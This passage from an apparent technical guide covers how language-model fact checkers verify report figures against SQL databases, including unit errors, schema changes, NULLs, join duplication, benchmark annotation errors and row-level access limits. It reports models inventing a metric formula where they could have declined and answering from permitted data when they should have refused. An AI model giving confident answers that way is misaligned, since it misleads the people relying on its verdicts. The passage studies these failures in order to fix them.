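Jayasekara and Trummer tested unit conversion with 20 claims from eight Wikipedia articles. CEDAR's F1 was 94.7% when the claims and the data used the same units. When they changed the data so that CEDAR had to convert units, its F1 fell to 88.9%. Most articles' scores barely changed. The clearest drop was in an article with only one claim, which CEDAR couldn't verify when it had to convert units.

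With so few claims, the whole drop could come from one more error. A checker that catches nine wrong claims and makes one mistake has an F1 of 94.7%, and one that catches eight and makes two mistakes has an F1 of 88.9%. The test suggests that models can convert units when the units are given, but it's too small to give a reliable error rate.

Scale errors cause more trouble, because CEDAR's order-of-magnitude filter can reject the right query. Suppose the report prints "$4.82 billion" instead of "$4.82 million". The model writes the right query, but its result, 4,820,000, is a thousand times smaller than the claim, so CEDAR rejects the query and tries again.

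When CEDAR reaches its agent, the hint that the result is smaller than the claimed value encourages the agent to look for a larger total. The agent might remove the dates or leave out the division by 100, but neither is likely to produce $4.82 billion. It might also decide that the column holds thousands and multiply by 1,000, which would match the claimed value exactly. CEDAR would then confirm a figure that is a thousand times too large.

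This makes scale errors riskier than most other errors. A query with the wrong filter rarely returns the same three digits as the claim, but one wrong conversion can make the correct total exactly match a wrong figure in the report.

If no attempt produces a match, CEDAR reaches the right verdict, but its published algorithm replaces the query attached to the claim with each new attempt. A reader who opens the query to see what went wrong may find the last failed attempt, even if the first query was correct.

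The filter could also reject good queries near a power of ten. If "same order of magnitude" means the same number of digits, $9.98 million and $10.02 million fail the test although they differ by only 0.4%, while $1.1 million and $9.9 million pass.

A better filter would calculate the ratio between the query result and the claimed figure before rejecting the query. If they differ by a factor of exactly 1,000, the query is probably right and the claim probably has a scale error. The checker could then stop, keep the query and flag the figure. If the ratio has no obvious explanation, such as 37, it would make sense to try another query.

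If CEDAR's queries run but none of their results matches the claim, it marks the claim as incorrect, even if every query left out the same conversion. If no query runs, it marks the claim as correct. Jayasekara and Trummer compare their system to a spell checker, where this second default is reasonable because people don't take the lack of a red underline as proof that a word is right. But it is dangerous in a checker that prints "confirmed" next to each figure.

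## Checking against the wrong table, column or definition

A query can run without an error, return a number in the right unit and still measure the wrong thing. The database checks that the SQL is valid and that the tables and columns exist, but not whether the "amount" column in one table matches the report's definition of revenue. When the checker uses the wrong table, column or definition, it flags correct figures or confirms wrong ones, and the query result doesn't reveal the mistake.

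### Schema changes with and without an error message

A checker may work from a saved description of the schema, because reading hundreds of tables for every claim takes time. The description goes out of date when someone changes the database. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about data, warns that the field names, metric definitions and query logic a model has learned can become outdated after such changes.

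Some changes cause an obvious failure. If the retailer renames "amount" to "amount_cents", the old query stops with an error, and the checker can read the schema again. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) found the same in data pipelines, which are programs that update a table as new data arrives. Kothari ran pipelines written by eleven models on data that arrived late, twice or out of order. Among pipelines that had passed an ordinary one-off test, between 7.0% and 79.2% silently gave wrong results, depending on the model. When the test added a new column partway through, none gave wrong results silently, because a pipeline that names a missing column crashes. A crash is noticeable at once, but Kothari points out that a wrong revenue total may surface a quarter later.

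Other changes cause no error. If the retailer moves its wholesale orders to a new table, the old query on "orders" still runs but leaves out wholesale revenue. If the retailer starts keeping cancelled orders in the "orders" table and marks them in a new "status" column, the old query counts them as revenue.

In *EvoSchema*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how well models adapt when they do get the new schema. They added, removed, renamed, split and merged columns and tables while keeping the questions the same. GPT-4's F1 for choosing the right tables was 89.0 on the original databases, 83.2 after they renamed columns and 80.7 after they split tables. The score of Code Llama, a small model trained only on the original schemas, fell from 89.8 to 57.9 when they added irrelevant tables. These models are old, and current ones should do better. Splitting a table is still likely to cause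 more trouble than renaming it, because the query then needs an extra join.

### Tables that look alike

Old databases accumulate copies of tables, so a company may have "orders", "orders_new" and "orders_backup", only one of which is current. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) imitates this problem in a test collection with three kinds of copy. The production copy is exact. The staging copy either repeats 10% of the rows or has 5% of its values blanked out. The testing copy holds a random 10% of the rows.

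If the retailer had staging and testing copies of its production table, a query for third-quarter revenue would return $4.82 million from the production table, about $5.30 million from the staging copy because of repeated rows, and about $0.48 million from the testing copy. The testing figure is close to a tenth of the correct one, so a checker could mistake the difference for a unit error.

The test collection labels its copies with suffixes such as "_prod" and "_test", which real companies may not do. Benchmarks often avoid the problem. Tomitsuka and colleagues built Argo-Bench without retired tables that overlap current ones, though they note that real databases collect such tables over years of migrations and acquisitions. So its scores probably overstate how well agents find the right table in an old database.

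The checker can often recognise a retired table by its latest date. If the newest order in "orders_backup" is from May, that table can't give third-quarter revenue. A copy refreshed every night passes this test, so the checker also needs to know which table the company treats as official.

### Missing values

SQL marks a missing value as NULL and leaves it out of many calculations without a warning. If three orders have amounts of $100, $50 and NULL, AVG returns $75, the average of the two known amounts. Filters can also drop missing values. The condition `region <> 'North'` (region is not North) excludes orders with no region, because comparing NULL with 'North' is neither true nor false. Revenue from the North plus revenue from everywhere else then comes to less than total revenue, so comparing that sum with the total is a good way to catch the error.

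Some missing values look like real ones. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) calls these disguised missing values and says they arise when, for example, a form requires an answer and people enter a default or a guess. If the system stored 0 for the unknown amount above, the average would fall to $50, and counting NULLs wouldn't reveal the problem.

*APEX-SQL* (2026) describes an agent that explores the data before it writes a query. Its instructions tell the agent to handle NULLs explicitly in totals, comparisons and joins.

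### Joins that repeat rows

Suppose order 1 came to $100 and contained three items, and order 2 came to $50 and contained one. The orders add up to $150. Joining them to the table of items repeats each order once per item:

| order_id | amount | item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Shirt |
| 1 | 100 | Belt |
| 1 | 100 | Socks |
| 2 | 50 | Hat |

This query adds up the "amount" column of the joined table:

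```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN order_items AS i ON i.order_id = o.order_id;
```

The query returns 100 + 100 + 100 + 50 = $350, about 2.33 times the correct total of $150. That ratio doesn't suggest any particular cause. It would be exactly 3 if every order had three items.

Three comparisons reveal the error:

| Test | Before the join | After the join |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rows | 2 | 4 |
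| Number of different order numbers | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of "amount" | $150 | $350 |

The row count alone isn't enough, because an ordinary join also drops orders that have no matching items. If order 1 has two items and order 2 has none, there are two rows both before and after the join, but order 1 is counted twice and order 2 is missing. Counting distinct order numbers shows the loss, because that count falls from two to one.

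The safest fix is to reduce the items table to one row per order before joining it. `SUM(DISTINCT amount)` adds each different amount only once, so it gives the correct $150 here but would count two separate $50 orders as one. `COUNT(DISTINCT order_id)` does work for counting orders, because every order has its own number.

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes software that enforces this rule. If a metric counts orders, the software rejects any query that counts rows of the item table instead. In Pillai's test on simulated data from car dealers, Claude Opus 4.8, given only the schema, made this kind of error on 15 of 100 questions. One of its queries counted each line of a repair order as a separate order.

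### Definitions that aren't in the schema

In Pillai's benchmark, "service revenue" covers only closed orders, retail customers, posted lines and active dealers. A model can't work that out from the words or the column names. With the schema alone, Opus 4.8 left out required filters on 78% of the questions. This is weak evidence about the model's ability to write SQL, since nobody had given it the rules.

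Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, give more examples from a sample retail database:

- "Sales" means online sales by convention, but the database also has a table of sales through all channels, and models picked the wrong one.
- The inventory table records the stock on hand every day. Models added up all the days and got about 1,000 times the real stock.
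- Promotion number 1 means "no discount", so a query about discounts has to exclude it.
- The data ends in 2009. Models took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today and got an empty result.

The inventory error comes from adding up stock levels from different days. The unit is right, but the error could easily mislead a checker that looks for unit errors, because its ratio is so close to 1,000.

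### Downtown Seattle

Theologitis and Suciu ran into several of these problems at once when they tested their checker, Thucy, on a news story. In 2025, the news site MyNorthwest reported that violent crime in downtown Seattle was 36% lower from June to August than in the same months of 2024.

Theologitis and Suciu gave Thucy the sentence and the police department's crime data. The sentence doesn't define "downtown", so Thucy used three neighbourhoods (Belltown, Downtown Commercial and Pioneer Square) and also tried adding Chinatown/International District. Violent crime had risen modestly or fallen slightly, depending on which neighbourhoods were included, and Thucy rated the sentence "Inaccurate".

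The choice of neighbourhoods was reasonable, but the column was a poor one to filter on because about half of its values were missing. Thucy's filter left out every crime with no recorded neighbourhood. Such omissions can distort a trend as well as a total. Suppose an area had 100 crimes one summer and 64 the next, a fall of 36%. If the police recorded the neighbourhood for 50% of the crimes in the first summer and 78% in the second, a query would count 50 crimes in each and show no change. Theologitis and Suciu don't say whether the missing share changed between the two actual summers.

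They then edited Thucy's SQL to define downtown by distance from the Central Library:

| Distance from the library | June–August 2024 | June–August 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 km | 30 | 37 | +23.3% |
| Under 0.7 km | 112 | 87 | −22.3% |
| Under 1.0 km | 178 | 146 | −18.0% |
| Under 1.5 km | 302 | 289 | −4.3% |

Moving the boundary by 200 metres turned a rise of 23% into a fall of 22%. None of the four distances gave 36%.

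The explanation was in the original source, a statement by the Downtown Seattle Association. The association gave the 36% figure for the police's "M sectors", which it described as the downtown core, but the news story left that out. When Theologitis and Suciu gave Thucy the fuller sentence, it filtered by police sector and found 105 violent crimes in the summer of 2024 and 67 in the summer of 2025. That is a fall of 36.19%, so the verdict was "Verified". The police department's online dashboard gave the same numbers.

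Even this check required choosing which date to count crimes by, which the sentence didn't specify. Thucy used the date each crime was reported, although it had used the date of the offence to check the city attorney's claim about all of Seattle. A crime committed in August and reported in September counts towards the summer only if the date of the offence is used.

The first verdict should have been "not enough information", with an explanation like this:

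```
claim:      violent crime in downtown Seattle fell 36%,
            June-August 2024 to June-August 2025
verdict:    not enough information
reason:     "downtown" has no agreed boundary in this data
results:    by neighbourhood: no fall near 36%
              (about half of the rows have no neighbourhood)
            within 0.7 km of the Central Library: 112 to 87, -22%
            within 1.5 km of the Central Library: 302 to 289, -4%
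to settle:  find out which area the officials counted
```

Thucy's report listed its neighbourhoods under "assumptions and notes", but a reader who saw only the verdict would have concluded that the officials were wrong.

The police sector was the right definition because the original source named it. Matching the 36% isn't enough by itself, because a checker that kept trying boundaries until one matched could confirm almost any figure.

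### Two actor columns or four

A report can also use different definitions for the same term in different places. Liu and colleagues found this in DataSTORM, whose conflict database records the people and groups involved in an event in two main columns, "actor1" and "actor2", and associated groups in two more, "assoc_actor_1" and "assoc_actor_2". To count events involving protesters, one query might search only the main columns, while another searches all four and finds more events. Both are sensible readings of "involving protesters", but their counts aren't comparable.

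DataSTORM is prone to this because its agents work on several questions separately. A query consistency module therefore compares their queries before the system uses the answers. It works in three steps:

1. It collects the questions and queries from the current round, along with those behind findings that the system has already stored.
2. A language model looks for queries that treat the same idea differently and writes follow-up requests to bring them into line.
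3. The agent that writes SQL revises the current queries and runs them again. The stored queries serve as a guide and don't change.

Liu and colleagues tested the module on ten topics. GPT-5 grouped the queries in each report that referred to the same thing, such as one armed group or one period, and judged whether their filters agreed. These are the average shares of groups that did:

| What the queries have in common | Without the module | With the module |
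|---|---|---|
| Base population | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Type of event | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Actor | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| What they count | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Place | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Period | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The module helped, but many inconsistencies remained, especially for actors. The scores come from a model's judgement of only ten reports, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

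DataSTORM's audit of 50 figures checked each query separately, so it couldn't reveal whether two queries that both seemed right used different definitions.

A figure checker can compare the report writer's recorded queries to see whether they define a term the same way. If "returning customers" means people with an earlier order in one paragraph and people with a loyalty card in another, the checker should flag the mismatch even if both figures pass. This comparison won't catch a wrong definition that the report uses consistently.

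### Wrong answers in the benchmarks

People who write queries for a living make these mistakes too, including in text-to-SQL benchmarks, which test how well models translate plain-English questions into SQL. These benchmarks pair each question with a reference query that a person wrote, and a model's query counts as right if it returns the same result. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two widely used benchmarks, BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow.

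In the audit, an agent running OpenAI's o3 model tested each reference query by running further queries on the database, and reported any problems. Two researchers then independently reviewed every example the agent had flagged, and the whole team of four settled disagreements. Finally, the team looked for the same mistakes in other examples and, for BIRD, added errors that the company Arcwise had found in an earlier audit.

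They found errors in 263 of BIRD Mini-Dev's 498 examples (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider examples with public reference queries (62.8%). The errors fell into four patterns, and some examples had more than one:

| Error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | 77 | 37 | The question is about utility patents, but the query includes all patents |
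| The query misreads the data or schema | 152 | 44 | A query about schools also includes school districts |
| The query or its notes get the subject wrong | 28 | 9 | The notes equate "K-12" with grades 1 to 12, but it includes kindergarten |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables |

Misreading the data or schema was the most common error in both benchmarks. In four of the Spider examples, a join or similar operation duplicated rows. The school districts were included because the column that separates them from schools was marked "unuseful" in the benchmark's own notes.

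The headline rates include ambiguous questions, where the reference query may be one of several fair readings. Even if ambiguity were the only fault in those examples, 37% of the BIRD examples and 48% of the Spider examples would still contain another kind of error. The audit probably missed some errors, since the agent caught only 138 of the 161 that Arcwise found. Spider's developers updated their reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu took their copy, so Spider's current error rate may be lower.

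To see how much the errors matter, the team checked a random sample of 100 examples from BIRD's larger development set and corrected the 48 that needed changes. They then tested 16 text-to-SQL agents on the original and corrected versions. The agents' scores changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms, and some agents moved nine places in the ranking. One agent, CHESS, went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. GSR improved slightly but fell from fourth to thirteenth because other agents improved more.

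A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was fairly representative. Its correlation with the ranking on the corrected sample was only 0.32.

When a reference query is wrong, agents that get the answer right lose marks and those that repeat the mistake gain them. In some examples, the annotators left out DISTINCT, so their queries counted the same thing more than once. CHESS often used DISTINCT, so it lost marks on the original version. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, also left it out on two questions and lost those marks only after the correction.

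Wrong reference queries can also distort a checker's score. A benchmark for checkers, such as ClaimDB, needs a correct verdict for each claim, and those verdicts may come from reference queries. Suppose a test has 100 claims that all match their reference queries, but 20 of the queries return wrong figures. A perfect checker flags those 20 claims, and the test counts the flags as false alarms. A checker that repeats the mistakes in the reference queries flags nothing and gets a perfect score.

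A wrong query can also return the right result by luck. One BIRD query sorted lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:05". The error didn't change the result until the team added a lap of more than ten minutes. For six of the 48 corrected examples, they had to change the data in this way to tell right queries from wrong ones.

Anyone testing a checker should therefore look into its disagreements with the reference answers before counting them as errors. An agent can help find suspicious reference answers. Jin and Zhu's agent cost $0.44 per example on BIRD, where 83% of its flags were right, and $1.11 per example on Spider, where 89% were right.

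### What each remedy can fix

Reading the schema each time the checker runs takes little compute and prevents errors from renamed or deleted columns, but it doesn't show what a column means or how much of it is empty. Thucy reads the schema for every claim and still used the half-empty neighbourhood column. Written notes in the schema can be wrong, like the one where a necessary column was labelled "unuseful".

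Profiling the columns fills part of this gap. A profile lists how many values are missing, how many different values there are, which are most common, and the smallest and largest. This query would have warned Thucy about the neighbourhoods:

```sql
SELECT EXTRACT(YEAR FROM report_datetime) AS year,
       COUNT(*)            AS crimes,
       COUNT(neighborhood) AS with_neighborhood
FROM crime_data
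GROUP BY 1
ORDER BY 1;
```

`COUNT(*)` counts all rows, while `COUNT(neighborhood)` skips those where the value is NULL, so the difference is the number of missing values. Comparing the two counts by year also shows whether the missing share has changed. If the table stores a dash or "unknown" instead of NULL, a list of the most common values will usually show it. DataSTORM already computes much of this for the columns in each query result, including the five most common values, to help its agents find patterns. A checker could profile every column it filters on and give a warning whenever it relies on one that is more than, say, 5% empty.

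A profile still can't show whether revenue includes cancelled orders, so the company has to write its definitions down, usually in a semantic layer. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a semantic layer as a formal mapping between business terms and the database. The layer contains the agreed formula for each metric and the joins and filters that queries may use.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev measured how much such definitions help. They gave three models 99 questions about the retail database, first with the schema alone and then with a short document that explained its tables, metrics and conventions:

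| Model | Schema only | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The document made far more difference than the choice of model. The size of the gain needs some caution, because Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, and they deliberately included questions that depend on the database's conventions. The models also had only one try at each question and couldn't explore the data, whereas stronger models with tools would discover some conventions themselves. Even with the definitions, almost a third of the answers were wrong.

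Pillai's results suggest that definitions are more reliable when software enforces them. In the car-dealer test, putting the definitions in the model's instructions was enough to eliminate both the missing filters and the row-counting errors. Pillai then tried 40 questions on real complaints to the US vehicle-safety regulator, with handwritten reference queries. The model answered 65% correctly with the schema alone, 68% with definitions and 100% when software also checked each query and returned any violations to the model. Most of the faults that remained with definitions but no software checks concerned which rows each user was allowed to see.

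Enforcement works only for metrics that someone has defined. In a harder test, one question involved "year-over-year change", which had no approved definition, and Opus 4.8 invented a formula in all three runs instead of declining to answer. A checker should return "not enough information" when a metric has no definition.

When the definitions don't cover something, stating the assumptions helps only if they can change the verdict. The checker should list the plausible definitions before it sees the claimed value, then run a query for each. If every result matches the claim, or none does, the choice of definition doesn't matter and the checker can give a normal verdict. If only some match, the verdict should be "not enough information", with the results shown side by side. This rule depends on a complete list. Thucy tried two definitions of "downtown" and neither matched, but both relied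 on the same half-empty column.

For the retailer, such a result might be "Revenue is $4.82 million with cancelled orders and $4.61 million without them. The report uses $4.82 million." The finance team can decide in a minute whether cancelled orders should count, and the checker should save the answer for the next report.

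## When the checker can see only part of the data

A checker with the right table and the right definition still gets the wrong total if it can't read all the rows. Its query scope is the set of tables, columns and rows that its account and tools let it read. Companies have good reasons to keep that scope narrow. Customer records are private, and whatever the checker reads may end up in its logs or on the servers of the company that runs the language model. Large results also cost money and can lead the model to make mistakes. In tests with *ClaimDB*, one careless query could return hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read.

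The limits take many forms, and most of them produce no error message:

| Limit | Example | What the checker notices |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden table | It can't read "returns" | An error if it names the table, nothing if its tools leave the table off the list |
| Hidden column | It can't read "customer_id" | An error, or masked values |
| Row-level security | It can read only some regions' orders | Usually nothing |
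| View (a stored query that works like a table) | "current_orders" leaves out archived orders | Nothing |
| Row cap | The tool returns the first 50 rows | Nothing, unless the tool reports the cut |
| Time limit | The database stops a query after 30 seconds | Usually an error |
| Sample | It works on a copy with a tenth of the orders | Nothing |
| Single-database tool | Wholesale orders are in another database | Nothing |

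An error is the safer outcome, because it signals that something is missing and the checker can return "not enough information". *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts MySQL, which rejects an unauthorised query with an error, with Snowflake, which can mask the values and return a result anyway. Database researchers call silent restriction the Truman model, after the film about a man who mistakes a television set for the real world. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* explains that a Truman system changes the result to fit the user's permissions, while a non-Truman system either runs the query unchanged or rejects it.

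A cap on the number of rows displayed does no harm when the database does the arithmetic. But if the cap is 50 and a checker tests "240 customers ordered more than ten times" by counting the displayed rows, it gets 50. The query tool can prevent this by fetching one row more than it displays and warning the checker if that extra row exists.

A checker's tools can also leave out a whole database without any warning. In Theologitis and Suciu's Thucy, each database has its own tools, and one example set covers Seattle, Portland and Los Angeles. If the two Portland lines were deleted from the configuration, Thucy could check a claim about West Coast crime against only the other two cities without any query failing.

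### Three regions out of five

Suppose the checker's account can read the retailer's orders from the North, South and East, but not from the West and Central regions. Its total is 1.40 + 1.10 + 0.92 = $3.42 million, which is 29% below the true $4.82 million:

| Claim in the report | Recomputed value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Revenue was $4.82 million" | $3.42 million | Contradicted, a false alarm |
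| "The North took 29% of revenue" | 41% | Contradicted, a false alarm |
| "The North's revenue was $1.40 million" | $1.40 million | Confirmed |
| "The North was the largest region" | Largest of three | Confirmed, but only by luck |

The last verdict happens to be right, but the checker would have reached it even if the West had sold twice as much as the North.

Now suppose the report writer has the same restriction, perhaps because it runs under the account of a manager who oversees those three regions. It writes, "Company revenue was $3.42 million, and the North took 41% of it." Replay confirms both figures because it uses the recorded account, which has access to the same rows. A fresh query from the checker's account confirms them too. But the figures are correct only for the three regions, not for the whole company. Someone in finance would probably notice the low total, but could easily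 miss the error if the report gave only the 41%.

### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

Row-level security attaches a filter to a table, and the database adds it to every query from the accounts it covers. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, these two commands would produce the restriction above:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY three_regions ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO figure_checker
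  USING (region IN ('North', 'South', 'East'));
```

The checker's query for total revenue doesn't change. It runs without an error and returns 3,420,000. The SQL doesn't mention regions, so nobody could find the restriction by reading it.

According to *Row Security Policies* in the PostgreSQL manual, a table starts with row-level security off, and any account with permission to read the table can read every row. Once someone turns it on, an account can see only the rows that a policy allows, so it sees none if the table has no policy. The checker's COUNT then returns 0 and its SUM returns NULL, as they would if the retailer had taken no orders.

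Superusers and accounts with the BYPASSRLS attribute always bypass the filter, and the table's owner normally does. An administrator who tests the checker's query from one of these accounts will get $4.82 million and may conclude that the checker works, so the test has to run from the checker's own account.

It also has to run over the checker's usual connection. In one of the manual's examples, an administrator can read a table of user accounts when connected on the database server itself but gets zero rows over the network, because a policy checks where the connection comes from.

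PostgreSQL has a setting for cases where a filtered result would be dangerous. The manual's example is a backup that silently leaves out rows. After this command, a query that a policy would filter fails with an error:

```sql
SET row_security = off;
```

Turning off the row security setting doesn't lift the restriction. According to postgresqlco.nf's *row security*, a reference page on the setting, PostgreSQL's backup program pg_dump turns it off by default, and anyone should do the same where limited row visibility could give incorrect results. This advice fits a figure checker well. Any user can change the setting for their own session, so the checker needs no special rights to turn it off.

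However, the setting blocks the checker from testing "The North's revenue was $1.40 million" as well as the company total, even though the account can read every order from the North. For claims that fall within a known scope, the checker can turn the setting back on. The setting also covers only row-level policies, so it gives no warning about a view that leaves out archived orders.

According to Google Cloud's *Using row-level security with other BigQuery features*, a user who isn't on the list for any of a table's row policies can still query the table. The query succeeds but returns no rows, and a message tells the user that the results may be filtered. A tool that passes only the rows to the language model would omit that message.

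### How language models handle hidden data

Models often answer from the data they can see. Fei and colleagues added roles and permissions to existing text-to-SQL benchmarks, so that each question comes from someone with access to only some of the columns. If the reference query needs a forbidden column, the model should refuse. The researchers gave five models the permissions and either the full schema or only the part the role could read.

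With the full schema, GPT-5-mini broke the rules on 12.7% of BIRD questions, either by using a forbidden column or by answering when it should have refused. When the researchers hid the forbidden part of the schema, the rate rose to 26.8%. In each run of 1,534 questions, the number it should have refused but answered using only permitted columns rose from about 126 to 266. Of the roughly 410 rule-breaking queries in each run with the forbidden part hidden, 380 returned a wrong result.

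The other four models broke the rules less often with the shorter schema, by 4 to 13 percentage points. But three of them also wrote more queries that answered from permitted columns when they should have refused. That is worse for a checker than an attempt to read a forbidden column, because the query returns a plausible number for a different question. When a query tries to read a forbidden column, the database can reject it, which shows that the checker's scope is too narrow. It therefore makes sense to include hidden tables and columns in the checker's schema, marked as unreadable, unless their names are themselves sensitive.

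Fei and colleagues ran a smaller test of limits on rows, with 134 questions. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.2% of cases and wrongly refused in 9.2%, while DeepSeek V3.2's coding variant broke them in 50.3%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. However, the models in this test had the row rule in their instructions, which a checker often doesn't have.

In Pillai's car-dealer test, a manager for the West region requested last month's service revenue. Claude Opus 4.8 had the schema and the user's identity but no rule restricting the rows, and it added up the revenue for every region. Across the 100 questions, it left out the required row restriction 78% of the time with the schema alone and 35% with the business definitions. The rate fell to zero when software supplied the restriction and rejected queries without it. That version used about five times as many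 tokens as the schema alone, mostly because of the long instructions, and took 1.3 times as long.

Pillai's approach helps with checking because it writes the restriction into the query itself. A recorded query that contains `region IN ('West')` shows that the result covers one region, and the checker can compare this with the report's sentence. A restriction applied inside the database does not appear in the recorded query.

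Separating the permission check from the query writing also helps. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) first had GPT-4o-mini check permissions and write the query together, then moved the check to a separate step that read the finished query. On BIRD, the F1 for refusals rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Longer and more complex permissions made every set-up less reliable. Ordinary code can do much of the checking by parsing the query and comparing its tables and columns with the permissions. This is safer than relying on the model's judgement, because ClaimDB found that models were poor at deciding when to return "not enough information".

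### Testing the scope with control totals

The checker's software should begin by recording the scope of both accounts: the databases, tables and columns each can read, any row policies and views, and the limits on rows and time. For the retailer, the record might be:

| | Report writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Account | report_reader | figure_checker |
| Orders it can read | All regions | North, South, East |
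| Hidden columns | None | customer_id |
| Rows displayed | 50 | 50 |
| Time limit | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |

Such a record can be wrong or out of date, so the next step is to test it with control totals. A control total is a figure that someone with full access has already established, and that shows whether a set of records is complete. An earlier quarter with closed accounts works well, because the test then doesn't depend on the figure under review. Suppose the finance team's books show 70,000 orders in the second quarter. The checker runs this query from its own account:

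```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)               AS orders,
       SUM(amount) / 100.0    AS revenue,
       COUNT(DISTINCT region) AS regions
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-04-01'
  AND order_date <  '2026-07-01';
```

| | Finance team's books | Checker's account |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 70,000 | 49,700 |
| Revenue | $4,300,000 | $3,050,000 |
| Regions | 5 | 3 |

All three numbers are too low, and the last one is a clue to the reason. The test needs both the count and the sum because a masked "amount" column would make the revenue wrong but leave the number of orders right. The control totals must also come from someone whose access is known to be complete. If they came from the report writer's account and it had the same restriction, the two columns would match even though both were wrong.

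The checker should then compare row counts for the claim itself. If the report writer's query for the third quarter covered 78,400 orders and the checker's covers 55,600, the two accounts probably have access to different rows. Equal counts suggest that the accounts have the same scope, but only the control totals can show that the scope is complete.

Finally, the software compares the scope with the claim. It can check the North's $1.40 million as usual. For the company total, it should return something like "Not enough information. This account can read three of the five regions, and their revenue was $3.42 million." If the report writer's account also failed the control totals, the figure may be correct but wrongly described as the company total. In that case, "Revenue in the North, South and East was $3.42 million" would be correct.

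### Claims that part of the data can settle

A narrow scope doesn't always mean "not enough information". If the missing rows could only add to a count or total, the visible rows set a minimum:

| Claim about the whole company | Visible rows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Some orders came to more than $5,000" | One such order | Confirmed |
| "No order came to more than $5,000" | One such order | Contradicted |
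| "No order came to more than $5,000" | No such order | Not enough information |
| "At least 50,000 orders came in" | 55,600 orders | Confirmed |
| "Revenue was $3.20 million" | $3.42 million | Contradicted |
| "Revenue was $4.82 million" | $3.42 million | Not enough information |
| "The average order was $61" | Any average | Not enough information |

The fifth row assumes that no hidden order has a negative amount. If the table records refunds as negative orders, the true total could be lower than the visible one, so the checker can't show that the claim is false.

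Missing rows can also make a count too high. To check "1,200 customers placed no order this quarter", the checker looks for customers without a matching order. If it can't see orders from the West, it will count customers who shop only there as having placed none.

With a random sample, by contrast, the checker can estimate the total. Suppose the checker has a random tenth of the 78,400 orders, and order amounts have a standard deviation of $60. Multiplying the sample's revenue by ten estimates total revenue with a margin of error of about 2%, which gives a range of roughly $4.72 million to $4.92 million. The checker can then reject a printed $48.2 million, but can't tell $4.82 million from $4.85 million.

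### Giving the checker more access

When too many claims come back as "not enough information", the company has to let the checker learn more about the hidden data. The main options differ in what they expose:

| Remedy | What the checker can settle | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Wider read-only account | Any claim about the data it can now read | Individual records |
| Pre-approved aggregate queries | Claims that someone foresaw | Totals, and anything a reader can work out from them |
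| Trusted service that returns only a verdict | Any claim the service can check | One small fact per verdict |

A read-only account can't change the data, but it can still leak it. Everything it reads may reach the model's provider, the logs and anyone who can manipulate the checker, for instance through hostile text stored in the data. The company can reduce this risk by giving the account all the rows but few columns. Checking revenue doesn't require customer numbers, so the retailer could use these commands in place of its existing permissions for the checker:

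```sql
GRANT SELECT (order_id, order_date, region, amount)
  ON orders TO figure_checker;

CREATE POLICY checker_all_rows ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO figure_checker
  USING (true);
```

PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with OR, so the new policy makes every order visible even if the three-region policy is still in place. The new policy is also narrower than BYPASSRLS, which would lift the filters on every table the account can read. A query that names a hidden column fails with "permission denied", so the checker will notice this limit. But a policy still applies to the table, so turning off "row_security" would now block every query on it, and the checker has to rely on control totals instead.

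Pre-approved queries let the checker verify figures without reading individual orders. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can write a security-definer function, which can use data that the account calling it can't read. The checker might supply a quarter and get back the company's revenue for that quarter. This works only for questions that someone anticipated, and if the report writer uses the same function, the check won't catch mistakes in it.

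Totals can also reveal hidden figures by subtraction. A checker that can read three regions and gets the company total of $4.82 million can work out that the other two brought in $1.40 million. If only Central were hidden, the subtraction would give its exact revenue. Pappachan warns in *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* that a query limited to non-sensitive data can still leak sensitive data in this way, because the two are related. Requiring a minimum number of orders behind each total helps protect individual customers, but it wouldn't hide Central's revenue.

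Access rules for totals can also conflict with those for rows. Lecture slides from Purdue University give the example of Adam, who may read only the toy department's rows. In one design, his query for the average salary covers the whole company. If he adds a condition that nearly every employee's name meets, he gets the toy department's average instead. A checker that added a seemingly harmless filter could likewise compute its figure from a different set of rows without warning.

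A trusted service has full access, runs the check itself and returns only "confirmed", "contradicted" or "not enough information". Repeated verdicts can still reveal a hidden figure. If Central's revenue is below $1 million, anyone who can submit claims can start with "Central's revenue was more than $500,000" and halve the range each time. Ten verdicts narrow it to within $1,000. The service should therefore accept only claims from actual reports and limit how many variations of a claim it checks.

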